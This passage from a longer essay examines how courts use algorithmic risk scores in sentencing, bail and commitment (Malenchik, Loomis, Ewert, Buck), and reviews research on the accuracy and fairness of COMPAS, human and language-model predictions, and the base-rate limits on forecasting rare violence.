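Malenchik, who was about 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. A probation officer assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers criminal history, work, family, friends and attitudes, among other subjects. He scored 41, in the high-risk category. The judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

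The Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence because the judge had relied mainly on other evidence, including his criminal record and his offending while on probation. It held that a score is neither an aggravating circumstance, which can justify a longer sentence, nor a mitigating one, which can justify a shorter sentence. A judge may use a score to decide how the person serves the sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or what treatment to order. The court also encouraged judges to use the scores.

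The court limited use of the scores partly because of the tool itself. To score the LSI-R, a probation officer has to assess things like how the person uses their time, and a judge who heard the same evidence might disagree. The manual also warns that the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

Another defendant complained that his judge had not counted a relatively low LSI-R score in his favour. The court took his case to decide it together with *Malenchik*, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010). Under the rule in *Malenchik*, his low score was not a mitigating circumstance.

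The rule treats high and low scores alike, but the length of a sentence is hard to separate from the manner of serving it. Malenchik's judge suspended two of the six years. If a different score had led the judge to suspend four, Malenchik would have faced two years in prison instead of four, though his sentence would still have been six years.

### Loomis and the three bars

In early 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences related to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, which together carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years. The prosecution dismissed the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

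The Department of Corrections' report to the judge included a COMPAS assessment, which scored Loomis from one to ten on his risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. All three scores were high. In the report, the department warned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

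The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including on supervision, and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

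Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the judge's use of COMPAS violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that the score described a group, so his sentence was not individualized, and that the tool took his gender into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent, but it restricted how judges may use the scores.

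### Can a defendant check a secret formula?

On accuracy, Loomis compared his case to earlier ones in which defendants had not seen the reports that judges used to sentence them. The court replied that he and the judge had the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions and answers, including one showing that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct any mistakes in the report and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

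This protects a defendant against a clerical error but does not let him find out how much the 12 arrests counted, or whether they should have counted so much. Marx and colleagues found that equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person, so a defendant whose answers are all correct may still score high only because of the model the developer chose. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know which state's population COMPAS was comparing Loomis with.

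The secrecy also affected the argument about gender, because the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. The state said that the tool compared each person with others of the same gender, and that ignoring gender would make the scores wrong for both men and women. The court agreed that using gender made the tool more accurate, and found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

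Suppose police rearrest 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women with a certain record, and the two groups are the same size. A tool that ignores gender would give everyone 30 percent, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. Including gender fixes both errors. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that this accuracy benefits the justice system "including defendants", but a man's estimated risk in this example would rise from 30 to 40 percent because of a trait he did not choose. Loomis had not argued that using gender denied him equal protection of the law, so the court did not decide that question.

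### A group score in an individual sentence

Loomis's argument about group data raises the blue bus problem in the context of sentencing. The court accepted his premise that COMPAS relies on group data. Thompson had compared COMPAS to the way insurers assess groups of drivers, and Northpointe's user guide stated that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level". The court gave the example of a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

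The court said that a sentence determined by such a score would raise due process concerns. But it reasoned that a judge who considers the score with other information can still pass an individualized sentence, and that more information helps the judge do so. The Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

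The court then required a set of written warnings in every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores. They tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not "a particular high-risk individual".
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
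- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and any such tool needs regular monitoring and updating.
- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Read literally, the warning about groups seems to contradict the court's permission to use the score. If COMPAS cannot identify a high-risk individual, it seems unable to help a judge decide whether Loomis in particular would be safe in the community. The warning makes more sense if "identify" means "establish". The group's rearrest rate is then a starting estimate, which the judge should adjust for facts that the tool leaves out. As with Daniel's parole, the judge will often have little data to guide the adjustment.

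The judge must also add facts that the score does not already include. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and the questions in Loomis's report covered his arrests, his new charges on probation and his returns to custody from parole. The judge separately cited his history and his record on supervision, and later said that the COMPAS result "reinforced" them. But arrests already counted in the score are not additional evidence. A judge who estimates a 60 percent risk from a record, then raises it to 80 percent because of a score calculated from that record, makes the same kind of mistake as the prosecutor in *Collins*, who multiplied the frequency of beards by the frequency of moustaches as if they were independent.

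A score can still be useful to a judge who has read the record, because its developer has compared many such records with what happened afterwards. A judge who thinks the risk is 60 percent might move towards 40 if a well-tested tool gives that figure. The judge is then using the score to correct an estimate, not as further evidence against the defendant. The Indiana court did not draw this distinction when it rejected the objection that LSI-R scores are duplicative. It reasoned that sentencing evidence often repeats itself. That is true, but a judge may mistake a repeated fact for a new one when it is presented as a number.

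### What does "not determinative" rule out?

Under *Loomis*, judges may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may use it as one factor, but not the determinative one, in deciding whether the person can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. They may also consider it when setting the conditions of supervision and when diverting low-risk people who would otherwise go to prison. A judge who considers a score must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

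These rules are difficult to apply together. Suppose two men commit the same offence, for which the judge would normally choose prison. The judge diverts the first man because his score is low, as the court permits, and sends the second, whose score is high, to prison. The judge never used a score as a reason to imprison anyone, but the second man would have been diverted if his score had been low.

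Loomis's own sentence was a difficult case under the rules, because the judge had cited COMPAS as a reason for ruling out probation. The court nonetheless found that the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight", relying on the judge's statement at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

The judge made that statement after Loomis had challenged the sentence. Even an honest judge may not know whether he would have chosen the same sentence without the score, because he cannot forget it and decide again. The court had some other support for its finding, because the judge had discussed the gravity of the offence and Loomis's record at length. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

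Requiring that other factors support the sentence is much weaker than requiring that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Suppose a judge is considering four years for Loomis, sees his three high risk scores and decides on six. The scores added two years, yet the judge can truthfully explain that the crime and the record independently support six, because they would support many sentences below the maximum of seventeen and a half years.

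The most workable interpretation of the court's rule is that a score must not be the only reason for a decision. If a score could never change an outcome, judges would have no reason to read it, and if it sometimes can, it will be determinative in the ordinary sense in some close cases. Requiring another reason still leaves COMPAS with considerable influence, since a judge can nearly always find one.

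Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. A judge who considers a score and lets it affect the sentence has relied on it to some degree, so her distinction leaves the same question open.

Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the lawyers on both sides had few answers when the court asked them how COMPAS worked. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but the court had refused it over her objection.

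The Wisconsin judges required warnings about a tool that they did not fully understand. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argues that the warnings are unlikely to work because a judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" still does not know how much to discount a score. The comment suggests excluding tools whose methods are secret, or limiting their use until more studies are available. Experiments could test whether warnings change judges' decisions. The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen most of the warnings, but the Wisconsin court upheld the sentence without sending the case back.

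### Disclosure after Loomis

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the question of disclosure to the states. In *State v. Walls*, decided the same year, a Kansas judge had used an LSI-R assessment to set the conditions of a defendant's probation. The defendant asked for the full assessment, but the judge let him see only a summary. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that this denied him due process because he could not challenge the information behind the scores.

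The Indiana court had rejected a similar complaint about the same tool, the LSI-R, in *Malenchik*. It thought a defendant who sees the result can present contrary evidence or challenge how the probation officer did the assessment. But the LSI-R depends partly on the officer's opinions, and a defendant who does not know that the officer marked his friendships as needing improvement is unlikely to call a friend to testify. The Kansas ruling would help less with COMPAS, because a defendant can have every answer on the form and still not know the formula that produces the score.

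A defendant must also object in time. In *State v. Guise* (2018), Iowa's highest court declined to decide whether a judge had violated due process by considering a risk tool, because the defendant had not raised the issue with that judge. To make Loomis's argument in Iowa, a defendant therefore needs to learn about the score before the sentencing hearing and have a lawyer who knows what to ask.

### Canada asks for the research

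Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man, had spent more than 30 years in Canadian federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five risk tools that the prison service used to assess him, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Static-99, which estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending. Ewert argued that the developers had tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

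Ewert's expert was Stephen Hart, the psychologist whose calculation of individual margins of error Imrey and Dawid refuted. Hart made a different argument here, testifying that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people, but that he could not say whether the difference was small or serious. The trial judge accepted his testimony. An appeals court ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools were likely to produce false results.

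The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed with the appeals court in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). A federal statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The question was therefore whether the service had taken those steps, and Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were inaccurate. The service had known since 2000 of the concern that the tools might work differently for Indigenous prisoners, and research was feasible, but it had done none. The court held that the service had to study this if it wished to keep using the tools.

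The government argued that an actuarial score cannot be called accurate or inaccurate, because a tool only predicts well or badly. The court answered that the service must then take steps to rely on scores that predict well. It also noted that a biased tool could endanger the public by underestimating risk.

*Loomis* and *Ewert* each concerned a tool that nobody had validated for the relevant population. In Wisconsin, the judge receives a warning, and the defendant bears the consequences if the tool does not work there. Canada instead requires the agency that chose the tool to find out whether it works. This places the burden of research on the party that holds the data, much as *Tyson Foods* made the employer bear the consequences of not recording its workers' time.

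The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. It declared that the prison service had breached its duty, but did not ban the tools. Two of the nine judges thought the statute required only accurate records of the scores, and would have dismissed his appeal entirely.

The court staff's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), describes the duty as showing that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners. Hill and Wolfe, who represented an Indigenous legal organisation in the case, point out in *Ewert v. Canada* that the public glimpses such decisions only through lawsuits like this one. Later Canadian judges have cited the case when sentencing Indigenous offenders. vLex's entry for the trial ruling, *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015), quotes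 one such decision, *R v Natomagan*, which repeats the trial judge's remark that a risk score sticks to an offender "like a branding".

### Race as a risk factor

Duane Buck's case arose under the same Texas law as Barefoot's. After convicting him of capital murder, the jury had to decide whether he was likely to be violent in the future. His own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who testified that Buck probably would not be. But Quijano's report listed race as a statistical factor, with the entry "Black: Increased probability". On cross-examination he confirmed that being Black increased a person's future dangerousness. The jury sentenced Buck to death.

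According to the UNC School of Government's case summary *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Buck's lawyer violated his right to effective legal representation by introducing this evidence. The Court reasoned that jurors had to make a speculative prediction, and that an expert had appeared to give them "hard statistical evidence". It rejected the argument that the testimony was too brief to matter, because "[s]ome toxins can be deadly in small doses".

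In *Barefoot*, the Court trusted jurors to recognise and discount bad predictions, but in *Buck* it did not trust them to discount a single racial statistic, even though the witness who gave it thought the defendant was probably not dangerous. The difference is understandable, because the testimony in *Buck* matched a stereotype that jurors might already have held. But Grigson's "one hundred percent" prediction in *Barefoot* was also potent, even without a stereotype to reinforce it.

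The Court objected that "[o]ur law punishes people for what they do, not who they are", but it did not say that the statistic was false. Quijano was referring to the overrepresentation of Black people among violent offenders, and much of the dispute about such figures concerns what causes them. The Court's principle resembles Jorgensen's rule against using unchosen traits as evidence. It would also count against a tool that raises a man's risk score because of his gender. The Wisconsin court had permitted this a year earlier, reasoning that it made the predictions more accurate. *Buck* does not settle that conflict, because the case was about a lawyer's incompetence and American courts treat classifications by race with more suspicion than classifications by gender.

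Developers can avoid a direct conflict with *Buck* by leaving race out of a tool. They may still include arrests, unemployment or relatives' criminal records, which can be correlated with race. A judge or jury would see a score that doesn't mention race, and it would be harder to object to than Quijano's report.

### Commitment after the sentence

American states can also confine people because of predicted crimes, without punishing them for past ones. The *Barefoot* majority noted that rejecting psychiatric predictions would cast doubt on civil commitment, because the Court had held in 1975 that a state cannot confine a nondangerous mental patient against his will.

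Several states use civil commitment to hold sex offenders who have finished their prison sentences. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), it required proof that the person has serious difficulty controlling his behaviour, to distinguish him from an ordinary criminal who may reoffend. A risk score cannot supply that proof, because two men with the same age and convictions can have the same score even if one cannot control himself and the other chooses to offend. The state needs evidence about the particular man's condition as well as a group's rate of reoffending.

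State courts have generally let juries hear the scores. The highest courts of Washington, in 2003, and Illinois, in 2004, accepted actuarial tools as evidence in these cases. Criticisms of a tool usually affect how much weight the jury gives it, as in *Barefoot*.

A Wisconsin judge who sees "high risk" on three bars has no threshold to compare it with when choosing a sentence, but a Washington jury does. The state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the man would more probably than not commit a predatory act of sexual violence if released. Suppose his score places him in a group of whom 35 percent reoffend. The state loses on that figure alone, so its expert has to explain why this man is more dangerous than others with the same score. The defence can then ask what evidence supports each addition to the 35 percent. A person can therefore benefit from a score when the law specifies how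 high it must be.

### Why do courts accept statistics about the future?

In *Barefoot*, Grigson answered a hypothetical by telling the jury what a man with Barefoot's history would do. In *Diaz*, the government conceded that an expert may not use a matching hypothetical to show what a defendant knew. The *Diaz* concession concerned a federal rule of evidence, while *Barefoot* concerned what the Constitution forbids in a state trial. Still, courts have been much more tolerant of group evidence when the question is about the future.

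One reason courts allow these scores is that they have no alternative. A future crime has left no traces, so a court cannot ask why a party has offered only a statistic. A judge who ignores the score has to rely on intuition, which worried the *Loomis* court. The lack of an alternative is a good reason to let a judge see a statistic, but it does not show that the statistic is strong enough to justify the judge's decision.

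Another reason, as Chiao points out, is that some legal questions are themselves about probability. The *Barefoot* jury had to answer such a question, which may explain why seven justices had found nothing improper in asking it in an earlier Texas case, *Jurek v. Texas* (1976).

Courts also use most forecasts after a conviction, when the defendant has lost the presumption of innocence, the rules of evidence are looser, and the judge can choose from a range of lawful sentences. This explains *Malenchik* and *Loomis* fairly well but fits bail and civil commitment poorly, because people awaiting trial have not been convicted of the charge and people facing commitment may never have committed a crime.

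Pundik's view that forecasting an act conflicts with blaming the person for it suggests a limit on the use of predictions, one that the Wisconsin court came close to adopting. The court reasoned that the risk of future crime should play no part in deciding how blameworthy an offender is, and that judges should not use that risk to give offenders more time than they deserve. *Barefoot* is hard to reconcile with this view because a prediction in that case determined whether the defendant was sentenced to death.

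A less flattering explanation is that mistaken forecasts are harder to see than mistaken convictions. If a court convicts the wrong person, a DNA test or a confession may later reveal it. But suppose judges detain 100 people who each have a 60 percent chance of reoffending, and that the estimate is correct. Forty of them would have stayed out of trouble, but none can prove it because they were detained. If the judges released all 100, the public would hear about the 60 who reoffended. So when a judge detains someone because of a high score, there is little risk that anyone will ever show the score was wrong about that person.

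## How well do machines predict conduct, and what do judges do with the result?

Measuring how often a risk score is right requires following people after courts release them. The news organisation ProPublica did this for COMPAS in 2016. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept only the pretrial scores, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

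The two-year sample had 7,214 people, and the predictions were right for about 65 percent of them. A separate score for violence did much worse, since only 20 percent of the people it flagged went on to commit a recorded violent crime. The general score ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, but it tended to make opposite errors for the two groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
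|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score (false positives) | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score (false negatives) | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63 percent | 59 percent |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a score that predicted they would. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that defendants with a medium or high score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

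### Why no tool could satisfy both sides

Both sets of figures were correct, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why they had to conflict. If a flag has the same error rates for both groups, it has the same likelihood ratio for both, so by Bayes's rule flagged people in the group with the higher base rate will reoffend more often. For flagged people in both groups to reoffend at the same rate, the flag must have a lower likelihood ratio for the group with the higher base rate. In Broward County the likelihood ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants.

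Chouldechova put this in a formula. If p is the base rate and V is the share of flags that are right, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − false negative rate)

If 61 percent of flags are right in both groups and the tool misses 35 percent of reoffenders in both, base rates of reoffending of 51 and 39 percent produce false positive rates of 43 and 27 percent. This gap can arise even if the model doesn't use race.

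Better prediction would shrink the gap between the false positive rates. If 90 percent of flags were right and nothing else changed, the rates would be about 8 and 5 percent. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong.

The conflict is between equal error rates and equally reliable flags, a narrower requirement than calibration. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports a method that adjusted the Broward scores so that they stayed calibrated for both races and a high-or-low label drawn from them had equal error rates. By Chouldechova's formula, a "high" label must then be right more often for the group with the higher base rate, which would resolve ProPublica's complaint about error rates but raise Northpointe's about reliability.

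The base rates are open to question. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in how ProPublica built its two-year samples, which makes the exact percentages less trustworthy but does not affect the algebra. The figures also count arrests, which are an imperfect record of offending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* tests models against simulated offences, because nobody directly observes the real ones, using data on 25,918 felony arrests from another US county. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate that group's offending.

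### Guessing from a short description

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used the Broward data to test whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. Each of 400 paid online participants read short descriptions of 50 defendants, covering sex, age and criminal history, and guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. After each guess, participants learned whether they were right.

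In Dressel and Farid's study, the average participant was right 62 percent of the time about whether a defendant would reoffend. The participants' pooled guesses were correct for 67 percent of defendants and COMPAS's predictions for 65.2 percent, which Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes as statistically the same. A simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67 percent, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). A little under half of these defendants reoffended, so predicting that none would reoffend would have been right slightly more than half the time.

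The crowd and COMPAS agreed on 69.2 percent of the defendants. Given their accuracy, this implies that both were wrong about nearly one defendant in five. Those defendants may have had records like those of reoffenders but stayed out of trouble, or the reverse. The crowd and COMPAS disagreed on about three defendants in ten despite being almost equally accurate, which is another example of predictive multiplicity.

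Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, disputed the claim that a two-fact formula had matched COMPAS, a tool with 137 inputs. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 describe what help a person needs, and the risk model uses only six. If so, the figure of 137 that Jorgensen and many others give exaggerates how much information COMPAS uses to predict reoffending. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their formula on the same data, which would make it look more accurate than it is. That is a fair question about the formula, but in its reply about inputs the company concedes that COMPAS predicts reoffending almost entirely from a few facts.

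### When the conditions change

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Unlike judges, participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and they read summaries containing only the most useful facts. In addition, nearly half of the defendants in the Broward data reoffended, so a person who did not know the base rate would be nearly right to assume even odds.

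Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. Under conditions like those of the original study, they got nearly the same result, with participants right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. They then asked participants to predict violent rearrest, which happened to only 11 percent of the defendants. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, participants who received feedback 83 percent, and participants without feedback 60 percent. The participants overestimated the risk even though they had repeatedly read that the base rate was low.

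A tool that predicted no violence from anyone would have matched the 89 percent, so Lin and colleagues also compared rankings. In one set of records from another tool, the LSI-R, 9 percent of people returned to prison. Participants read 15 facts about each person, including work, schooling and drug use. The half they ranked riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from picking names at random. The half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R included 74 percent, and the half ranked riskiest by a statistical model using the same 15 facts included 80 percent. Having more facts improved the model's rankings but not the participants'.

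People can therefore predict as accurately as a formula when most of the useful information is in two or three facts and someone keeps correcting them. Courts rarely provide these conditions. But the participants were not judges, who may learn from experience and see things that forms don't record.

### Twelve thousand facts about a family

A commercial tool that does only slightly better than two facts may need more data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether more data improves prediction, on a larger scale though not with crime, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, tested the children, and visited their homes.

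Researchers in the contest received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, eviction, and whether a parent or other main carer lost a job. The organisers kept the remaining families' outcomes hidden until the end, so nobody could tune a model to them.

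On the scoring scale, 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best score among 160 teams was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For events such as eviction, the large errors were for the families that experienced the event.

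### Is the limit in the model, the data or the life?

The contest ended in 2017, and machine learning has improved enormously since then. Whether that would help depends on where the error came from. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide it into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

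Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people who are identical on every recorded fact. Learning error is how far the forecast is from the true average for those people. A better model can reduce only learning error. For the men who shared Daniel's age, record, work and treatment, the 30 percent forecast had an average squared error of 0.21. If 30 percent is their true rate, all of that error is irreducible, and no model using only those facts can do better.

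Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study, choosing many whose children's grades the best model had predicted poorly. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the last data collection, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of high school. Charles had unusually bad grades in the one term that counted because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

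Other causes were already present when the researchers collected the data, but the data left them out or recorded them only crudely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, but no question covered this. Hennessey told the interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available, although the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

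Recording more facts would reduce this kind of irreducible error, but it would make learning harder. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there are more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Daniel's parole board faced this difficulty when only six men matched him on everything.

The evidence on crime suggests that the tools courts use now are limited more by their inputs than by their models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts reoffending better than older formulas. They suggest this is because the usual inputs are a few facts such as age, criminal record and employment. Machine learning gains most from rich material such as text and images.

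Some of the remaining error arises because later events influence conduct. A parole board cannot know about a job offer or a quarrel that will come months after its decision. The contest's school predictions looked six years ahead, but most forecasts in court cover two years or less, which leaves less time for unforeseen events. The contest therefore gives a reason to expect a limit on how accurately reoffending can be predicted, but it does not show where that limit is.

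### What language models add

Language models can use detailed written material that older tools ignore. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) found that measures a language model took from residents' written exchanges in low-security correctional facilities helped predict who would reoffend. The text was competing with weak alternatives, because the facilities had few other useful facts about the residents.

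General knowledge alone seems to add less. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model, presumably trained on a great deal of text about reoffending, could improve predictions made from a table of ordinary facts about defendants. The model's predictions explained nothing beyond what the table already explained. In those data even a defendant's previous record did not predict reoffending, so there may have been no pattern to find.

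*AgenticSimLaw* (2026) tested four commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 on 100 cases. Their accuracy ranged from 34 to 71 percent, depending on the model and the instructions. Of the 100 people, 71 had reoffended, and the published counts imply that the three runs that scored 71 percent predicted reoffending for everybody. Much stronger models now exist, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems could do. But they show that an accuracy figure alone can hide a model's failure to distinguish one person from another.

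An essay can reveal a stable trait such as vocabulary because that trait affects almost every sentence a person writes. A robbery is a single act that depends on the person's traits and on the circumstances that day. A model can therefore describe very accurately what a kind of person usually does and still predict poorly whether a particular person of that kind will do something rare.

### Rare violence

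Courts often care most about violent crime, which is much less common than arrest in general. In most American jurisdictions, between 2 and 5 percent of people on pretrial release are arrested for a violent felony. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how predictive a flag must be at such rates. He estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for the COMPAS violence score in Broward County, where 17.3 percent of people met a broader definition of violent reoffending, and applies that ratio to lower base rates. The last two columns follow from Bayes's rule.

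| Base rate of violence | Share of flags that are right, with a ratio of 4.3 | Ratio needed for half to be right | Ratio needed for three-quarters to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3 percent | 47 percent | 4.8 | 14 |
| 5 percent | 18 percent | 19 | 57 |
| 3 percent | 12 percent | 32 | 97 |
| 2 percent | 8 percent | 49 | 147 |

At a base rate of 3 percent, a court that detained everyone flagged for violence would hold eight or nine people for each one who would have been arrested for it. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put clear and convincing evidence, the federal standard for detaining someone as dangerous, at about 75 percent on average. The share of flagged people who would have been arrested for violence is far below that.

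Recalibrating the scores would not help, because changing "60 percent" to "12 percent" for everyone in the top band would make the number accurate but leave the same people in the band. Raising the cutoff can help, because a stricter flag usually has a higher likelihood ratio, but it also flags fewer people. Pollanen notes that the PSA, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 for violence, ranks people so weakly that a cutoff strict enough to make half the flags right would miss most of the people who go on to be violent.

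The table applies a ratio from one county and one definition of violence to others, so its middle figures are rough. They would have to be wrong by a factor of seven to change the conclusion at a 3 percent base rate. Pollanen also considers the possibility that the true base rate is higher than it seems, because judges may already detain the most dangerous people. Even at 6 percent, the required ratio would be about 16.

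He also argues that heavier policing can make predictions less reliable for the group it targets. In a simplified model, two groups have the same 3 percent rate of violence, but heavier policing gives one group more recorded risk factors, including among people who will never be violent. Flags are right 64 percent of the time for the less policed group and 11 percent for the other. The first figure requires a likelihood ratio of about 57, far above anything Pollanen reports for real tools, so the gap is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

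The arithmetic limits judges as much as software, because it depends on how informative the evidence is, not on who weighs it. Police records of age and past arrests are unlikely to reach a ratio of 97, but a message in which the defendant threatens a witness to keep her from testifying might.

### Comparing judges with software

Judges can see such a message, or a defendant's manner in court, when a tool cannot. Researchers can't tell whether this makes judges better forecasters without knowing what detained people would have done if released, which nobody knows. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) calls the problem unavoidable, because each defendant is either released or not.

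The gap also distorts what a model learns. Suppose a judge detains every young man who has threatened a witness and releases the rest, most of whom cause no trouble. A model trained on data from the released men will learn that young men are low-risk. A court that relies on the model may then release young men who have threatened witnesses, even though the records contain no outcomes for such men.

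Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this problem in 2018. They trained a model on 758,027 New York City cases, according to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026). Their method relied on the courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges releasing many more people than others. In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 17 miss a hearing or are rearrested. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 do. The model then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If seven of those ten are among the 20, the remaining 80 include only 13 failures, compared with the strict judge's 17. Every outcome in this comparison is known because the lenient judge released all 90.

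Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using a model in bail decisions could cut failures, mostly missed hearings, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more failures. It could also reduce racial disparities. The judges released people with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 percent risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release people with bad records and minor charges and to jail low-risk people with serious charges.

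These results come from simulations, and the method provides no evidence about the people whom even the lenient judge detained, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions for them. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in prediction, and that a model would improve on their decisions in those cases. Replacing every judge's decision with the model's gave ambiguous results.

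A simple points table may also do worse than judges. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's recommendations on cash bail with judges' own decisions and found that the PSA made more errors, mostly by being too harsh. So the nine-fact tool that many courts use may not beat the average judge, even though a model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases may.

Utah offers a cleaner setting for such comparisons. *Triage Score* (2026) describes an experiment there in which only some judges received the PSA for the first release decision. The judges decided from documents, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same documents. The judges could not react to a defendant's tattoo or tone of voice, so researchers can compare released and detained people who looked alike to the judge.

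### What judges do when they have a score

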